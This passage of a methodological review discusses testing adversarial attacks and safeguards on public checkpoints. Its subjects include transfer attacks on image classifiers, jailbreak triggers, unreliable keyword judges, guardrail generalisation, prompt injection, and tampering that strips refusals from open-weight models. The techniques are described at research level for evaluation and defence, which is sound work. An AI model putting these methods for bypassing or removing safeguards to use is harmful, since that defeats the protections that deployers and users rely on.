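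Later papers report much higher success rates on Google's service. *StyLess* (2023) reports 85.2% with one ResNet-50 surrogate, compared with 75.6% for an earlier method. It counts an attack as successful when the service's top label changes, which is easier than removing every acceptable label. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong class. That class appeared among the ten returned labels for 342 of 500 images (68%), compared with 232 for the method the paper improved on. Even allowing for the different measures, this is far above the 10% Mao and colleagues measured at Google, so their figure for targeted attacks now looks out of date. Nobody can check these results on the same target today unless Google has kept its old model, whereas a public checkpoint's weights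 remain available to anyone who saves a copy.

### Retrained defences and added defences

Bunzel distinguishes adversarial training from defences that clean the input before classification and from detectors that flag suspicious images. The last two can usually work with an existing checkpoint, so a tester can apply them to a hundred public models without changing any weights.

Adversarial training and PubDef each produce a new model. A tester can attack checkpoints that others have trained with these defences and published, or she can fine-tune public checkpoints with the defence and attack the results. The second approach tests a training recipe on models she has partly trained herself. As with planted backdoors, it also requires a control version of each checkpoint, fine-tuned for equally long on unaltered images.

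In some experiments, Sitawarin and colleagues add a defence that puts random noise on each incoming image to disrupt query attacks. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under the Square attack, with and without the stronger of two noise levels.

| Model | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
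| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Adding noise protected the undefended model against a 1,000-query attack almost as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary images less. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one attack. A tester could check it on 40 public classifiers from different families in a few days, because none of them would need training.

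She couldn't use the RobustBench rankings for this, because RobustBench requires a model to always give the same output for the same image, and random noise breaks that rule. She would have to design an attack that accounts for the noise, for instance by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of each image. Awad and colleagues note that many early defences only hid the gradient, and that attackers got around them by adapting their methods.

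The noise also protects only a service that controls the input, since anyone who downloads the checkpoint can leave the noise out. If a company adds noise to a public checkpoint and sells access, an attacker who recognises the checkpoint can run PGD on the original weights and send the resulting images to the company. A test of any added defence on public checkpoints should include this attack, because the attacker can prepare the images without querying the service, using a surrogate with the same weights as the target.

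## Testing jailbreaks and safeguards on language model checkpoints

Few research groups can afford to train a large language model, so most jailbreak studies test models that someone else trained. However, they tend to use only a few popular ones. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) note in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that most evaluations cover a single model or a few similar ones. Results for two well-known Llama models, for example, may not hold for thousands of less popular checkpoints, including versions that other people have fine-tuned or quantized.

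Jailbreaks and safeguards are also harder to measure than attacks and defences on image classifiers, because the score depends on who or what judges the model's replies, and those replies can change with the instructions and settings.

### Triggers that were supposed to work on every model

Researchers had reported that strings of characters called triggers could jailbreak many models after being optimised against only one. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models and found that the triggers transferred inconsistently among them.

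They also optimised triggers directly on each kind of model. Models trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak even with these triggers. Models trained only on example answers refused many unsafe requests but were highly susceptible to triggers.

Later work suggests that the resistant models may have resisted mainly this type of attack. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, cites attacks adapted to their targets that succeeded almost every time on leading safety-trained models. However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that attacks that edit a model's weights had less effect on recent open models than on older ones.

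### How test conditions can look like differences between models

Most studies use a program to check whether a reply complies with the request. The simplest programs search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that", while others use a second language model to classify the reply.

Helm and colleagues tested 79 models using both a keyword judge and a language model judge. The keyword judge counted a reply as a success if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The attack prompts succeeded 51.3% of the time on average under this judge, but only 22.6% under the language model judge, which assessed whether the reply gave substantive help. Whether these prompts usually work therefore depends on the judge. The judges agreed much more closely on the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.87.

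A judge can also make more mistakes on some models than on others. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models. Their language model judge gave similar success rates for Llama-3-8B (17.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%). Their keyword judge gave 16.8% and 40.8%, which looks like a serious decline in safety between versions.

The keyword judge missed refusals such as "I can't" when a model wrote them with curly apostrophes, because its list of refusal phrases used only straight ones. At least 49 of the 102 successes it counted for Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind, and removing only those 49 lowers the model's rate to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven models under the keyword judge but the second least vulnerable under the language model judge.

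If c is the true share of replies that comply, h the share of compliant replies that the judge recognises and f the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance, then:

measured success rate = c × h + (1 − c) × f

Suppose two models both comply 18% of the time, and the judge recognises 95% of compliant replies from each. If it misreads 5% of refusals from one model and 28% from the other, it will report success rates of 21% and 40%. A tester can estimate h and f by labelling a sample of replies from each model herself, and then correct the result:

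c = (measured success rate − f) / (h − f)

Language model judges need the same check. Niloy and Rahaman counted 29.1% of replies as fully or partly harmful, but their judge rated only 2.6% as fully harmful. They had not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

The system prompt, the instructions a deployer places before the conversation, can affect attack success as much as the choice of model. Helm and colleagues tested one small model, Gemma-3-4b, with 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Niloy and Rahaman found a narrower range across seven models, from 17.2% to 62.0%, although the two studies used different attack prompts and judges. If one model is tested with a cautious system prompt and another with none, the difference in their results may come from the prompts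 rather than the weights.

Guardrail models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, can also be sensitive to instructions. Young tested five of them with seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point.

Sampling settings are another source of false differences. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. If a model complies with a request on 10% of attempts, a study that uses one attempt will usually record a refusal, while a study that uses ten and counts any compliance as a success will record a success 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines how much safety scores vary with temperature and with the random seed used in training. It covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints but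 only two base models, so it is better evidence about this variation than about differences between model families.

Commercial services may also filter requests before they reach the model. Helm and colleagues count such blocks as refusals, which makes sense for a test of the service. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't get that filter, so a test of a public checkpoint should run the weights directly.

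### Predicting which models are vulnerable

In the broadest study here, Helm and colleagues collected replies from 82 models by 24 providers. The models range from Llama 3.2 1B to commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave each model the same 2,622 prompts, 254 of them harmless, with no system prompt and a temperature of 1.0.

The researchers placed the models on a map according to their replies:

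1. Send all models the same prompts.
2. Use an embedding model to convert each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of models.
4. Give each model eight coordinates, chosen so that distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible.

If a and b are the lists of numbers for two models' replies to the same prompt, the distance between the models is:

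distance = √(average over all prompts of the squared distance between a and b)

Predicting vulnerability this way requires no access to the weights, so it works for commercial models too. Harmless prompts were about as useful for the prediction as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester may be able to get a first estimate without sending any harmful prompts.

To test the predictions, the researchers repeatedly split 79 models at random into 50 whose success rates they knew and 29 whose rates they had to predict. They excluded the other three models because of missing replies. They predicted each of the 29 rates by combining the success rates of models in similar positions on the map with the model's own success rate on a few prompts.

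Adding the map reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 points with ten and 0.3 points with 50, compared with using the new model's own replies alone. The combined estimate also did better than assuming that a model matched its provider's average.

A Rasch model, a statistical method that allows for some prompts being more effective than others, was a stronger alternative. With five prompts, its average error was 12.5 points under the keyword judge. Combining its estimate with the other two reduced the error to 10.8 points. That may be accurate enough to decide which models to examine first, but not to certify one as safe.

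The researchers also tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. They report average precision across thresholds, on which guessing would score about 0.25. The combined estimate scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, which they describe as a saving of about 98% compared with sending every prompt. Most of that saving comes from using a small random sample of prompts, since the map hardly improves the estimated success rate with 50 or more prompts.

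The random division probably makes the map look better than it would on an unfamiliar model family. For example, the 79 models include three versions of GPT-4o. When one of them was among the models to predict, at least one of the others was among the known models about 87% of the time. Leaving out all models from one provider at a time would be a stricter test.

The collection consists of official releases, some of them closed, from companies and research institutes. It is therefore also not a random sample of public checkpoints, and it doesn't represent the many community fine-tunes on the Hugging Face Hub.

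### Whether a defence tuned on one model protects another

Helm and colleagues used the same map to study a simple defence, which places one example of a harmful request and a refusal before each user's message. They prepared 220 such examples and, for each of 23 development models, looked for the one that worked best. They chose 13 of these models by k-medoids, the clustering method described earlier, and 10 at random from the rest.

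They then tried each model's best example on 30 other models, using 550 attack prompts. Their analysis covers 51 target models that received defences from at least three development models. For 30 of these, they could compare the defence from the nearest development model on the map with one from a development model by the same provider.

| Source of the defence | Fall in attack success, keyword judge | Fall in attack success, language model judge |
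|---|---|---|
| Nearest model on the map | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

The nearest model's defence was better for 14 targets and the same-provider model's for eight, with eight ties. That count is weak evidence, because 22 coin tosses would give 14 or more heads about 14% of the time. The margins under the keyword judge were more convincing. The nearest model's defence was typically ahead by 8.7 points when it won, compared with 0.8 points when the other won. Under the language model judge, however, the average advantage was less than one point.

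Under the keyword judge, choosing a model from the same provider was no better than choosing a development model at random. A shared provider is therefore a poor guide to which of these defences will work, even though related models often share weaknesses.

Defences from three well-chosen development models achieved 93% of the benefit of having all 23 when scored by the keyword judge, and 99% when scored by the language model judge. This result comes from only 15 targets and may reflect the examples as much as the models. On the same targets, using the single best example for every target worked as well as picking one from the nearest model, or slightly better. The tester would still have to find that example, but might not need a map to do so.

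The defence also made models refuse harmless requests. Compliance with these fell from 73% to 41% on the development models under the keyword judge, and from 68% to 47% under the other judge. On attack prompts that the researchers had not used for tuning, compliance with harmful requests fell by about as much as compliance with harmless ones. The example seems to have made the models more cautious in general, not better at recognising harm. The study therefore shows that this general caution carries over to other models, but provides little evidence on whether a more selective defence would.

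Niloy and Rahaman tested a defence that has the target model rewrite each request before answering it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. They tested only these two models, with 20 prompts each, so the rise on Mistral-7B was from 10 successes to 12 and could easily be chance.

The drop on Llama-3.1-8B, from nine successes to one, is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers scored it with the keyword judge, which often misclassified that model's refusals as successes. Some of the original nine may have been refusals, and rewriting the request may have changed only how those refusals were worded. They call the defence results provisional.

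### Stable rankings, unstable success rates

An attack's rank among other attacks may carry over to another checkpoint even when its success rate does not. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested six versions of Laya, an open model that picks one of several listed options instead of writing text. The attacker hides a sentence in the input to steer the choice. This is prompt injection, not a jailbreak, but it raises the same problem of generalising results to other checkpoints.

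| Version of Laya | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Released model | 55.8% |
| Second released version | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned version | 31.2% |
| Same fine-tuning with another random seed | 29.5% |
| Version also fine-tuned on other languages | 21.6% |
| Version with extra training on injected sentences | 2.7% |

The researchers compared 45 attack variants on the released model and on their fine-tuned version. The variants' success rates on the two models had a rank correlation of 0.95, so an attacker could use the public model to choose a good variant for someone's private fine-tune. But nobody could infer the success rate itself this way, because it ranged from 2.7% to 55.8% across the six versions. Training with two random seeds gave similar results, so repeating the training would not have revealed this range.

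All six versions share the same base, and the researchers made four of them. The correlation also describes only one pair, a model and its direct descendant. Niloy and Rahaman tested seven models from five developers, and the most successful type of attack varied between models. Disguised text had the highest or joint highest success rate on four models, and hypothetical framing had the highest on the other three.

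Niloy and Rahaman also conclude that a model's size does not predict its resistance. The larger models in their study tended to be less vulnerable, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate. That correlation is not statistically significant, since the threshold for seven models is about 0.79 in either direction, but a sample this small can't rule out a strong relationship.

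### New prompts and new models

A safeguard can work on many models but only for familiar prompts. Young tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

The public set also contains about 500 harmless prompts, compared with ten in the new set. A guardrail that lets almost everything through will therefore do much better on the public set, even if none of the prompts were in its training data.

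The results for the harmful prompts alone can be estimated from the published totals. The estimates below are ranges because the results for the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

| Guardrail | Accuracy on all prompts, public and new | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% and 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% and 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

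Qwen3Guard-8B's decline is therefore real, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point decline comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. It detected roughly the same small share of harmful requests in both sets.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B may have seen some of the public prompts during training. That is possible, but the new prompts were also subtler, presenting requests as ordinary business or research tasks, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by writing new prompts in the style of the public ones. If accuracy on these stayed near 91%, subtlety would be the main cause of the drop.

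The guardrails that seemed to generalise best, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, classified only about half of the new prompts correctly. They also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Since 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, a guardrail that blocked everything would score 93% on them. A new test set needs enough harmless requests to show when a guardrail blocks too much.

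A study that wants to generalise to both new prompts and new guardrails needs a sample of each.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards by training it further or editing the weights, which researchers call tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine such attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

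For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published with built-in defences, so the result shows that none of these defences withstands every attack. It is weaker statistical evidence about all open models, because the 21 tested come from only the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. There is still reason to expect the result to hold for other open models, since training can change any behaviour stored in the weights.

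Other findings differed even between these families. Qwen3 models with chat and safety training tended to resist tampering slightly better than their base models, but in the Llama 3 family, models with this training did slightly worse.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and attacked the defended models. One defence, TAR, lowered the average score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, about the level of guessing, and the average score after attacks was still at least 0.70.

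The defences worked better against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With settings tuned for each model, a defence called Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A paper reporting only the Qwen result would have been very misleading. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82 on any of the three models.

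*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a different defence on eight models. The developer trains the model so that, once an attacker removes its refusals, many of its answers to dangerous questions contain serious errors. The defence doesn't try to preserve the refusals themselves. All but Qwen3.5-9B met the study's success criteria. For the other seven, judges found fatal errors in 51% to 90% of answers after an attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models.

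The test included Qwen3.8-27B, which was released after the training recipe and test questions were final. This reduces the risk that the recipe suited only the models used to develop it. But Qwen3.8-27B has close relatives in the study, since five of the eight models are Qwen models. If those five belong to one family, the study covers four families, not the five that the paper counts. Even if all eight models were independent, one failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 47% in the wider population of models.

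### Community fine-tunes

The studies so far mostly used official releases or models that the researchers had modified themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested fine-tunes that other people had published on the Hugging Face Hub. They began with about 2,700 descendants of four small base models, filtered them by keyword and had a language model score their documentation. They then picked a varied selection by hand from the best-documented ones. Their main results cover 14 checkpoints from two families, including the original models.

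The table shows how seven Llama fine-tunes differ from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in percentage points. Positive numbers are better.

| Fine-tune | Resistance to harmful requests | Resistance to cyber misuse | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
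| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. That figure includes the original base model, which never had the chat and safety training that a fine-tune could erode. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval, based on the seven models, from a loss of 8.7 to a gain of 2.5. One fine-tune, Aegis-SFT-DPO, accounts for most of the loss. These results show that some public fine-tunes are considerably less safe than the original, but not that the typical one is. In the Qwen family, resistance to harmful requests did not fall on average. The main problem was that fine-tunes refused more harmless requests.

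The "abliterated" version lost only 1.9 points, even though its weights had been edited to remove the model's refusals. Either the edit had little effect or the score misses much of what refusals do in such a small model. All seven fine-tunes also lost general ability, which could make some of them look safer than they are, because a less capable model may give less useful help with harmful requests.

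Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the fine-tunes with a small weight update calculated once from each original model. The update raised resistance to harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average in the Llama family, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen family, resistance also rose, but with larger side effects. The researchers did not train the models on which they tested this defence, and their main experiment covered only these two families.

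### Quantized copies

A quantized copy makes a cleaner comparison than a fine-tune because it hasn't been trained further on new data. Niloy and Rahaman may have tested quantized copies, since they ran their seven models with Ollama, a program whose default downloads are usually quantized.

A tester could send the same 500 harmful requests to an original model and its quantized copy, with identical settings. Suppose both comply with 90 requests, only the copy complies with another 25, and only the original with another ten. The copy then complies with 23% of the requests and the original with 20%. If quantization made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to ten would occur about 1.7% of the time.

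She should also run the original twice, because some replies will change between runs at a temperature above zero. If those two runs also differ on about 35 requests, most of the individual changes are due to sampling, although the copy may still comply slightly more often overall. To draw conclusions about quantized copies in general, she would have to repeat the comparison across several model families and quantization methods.
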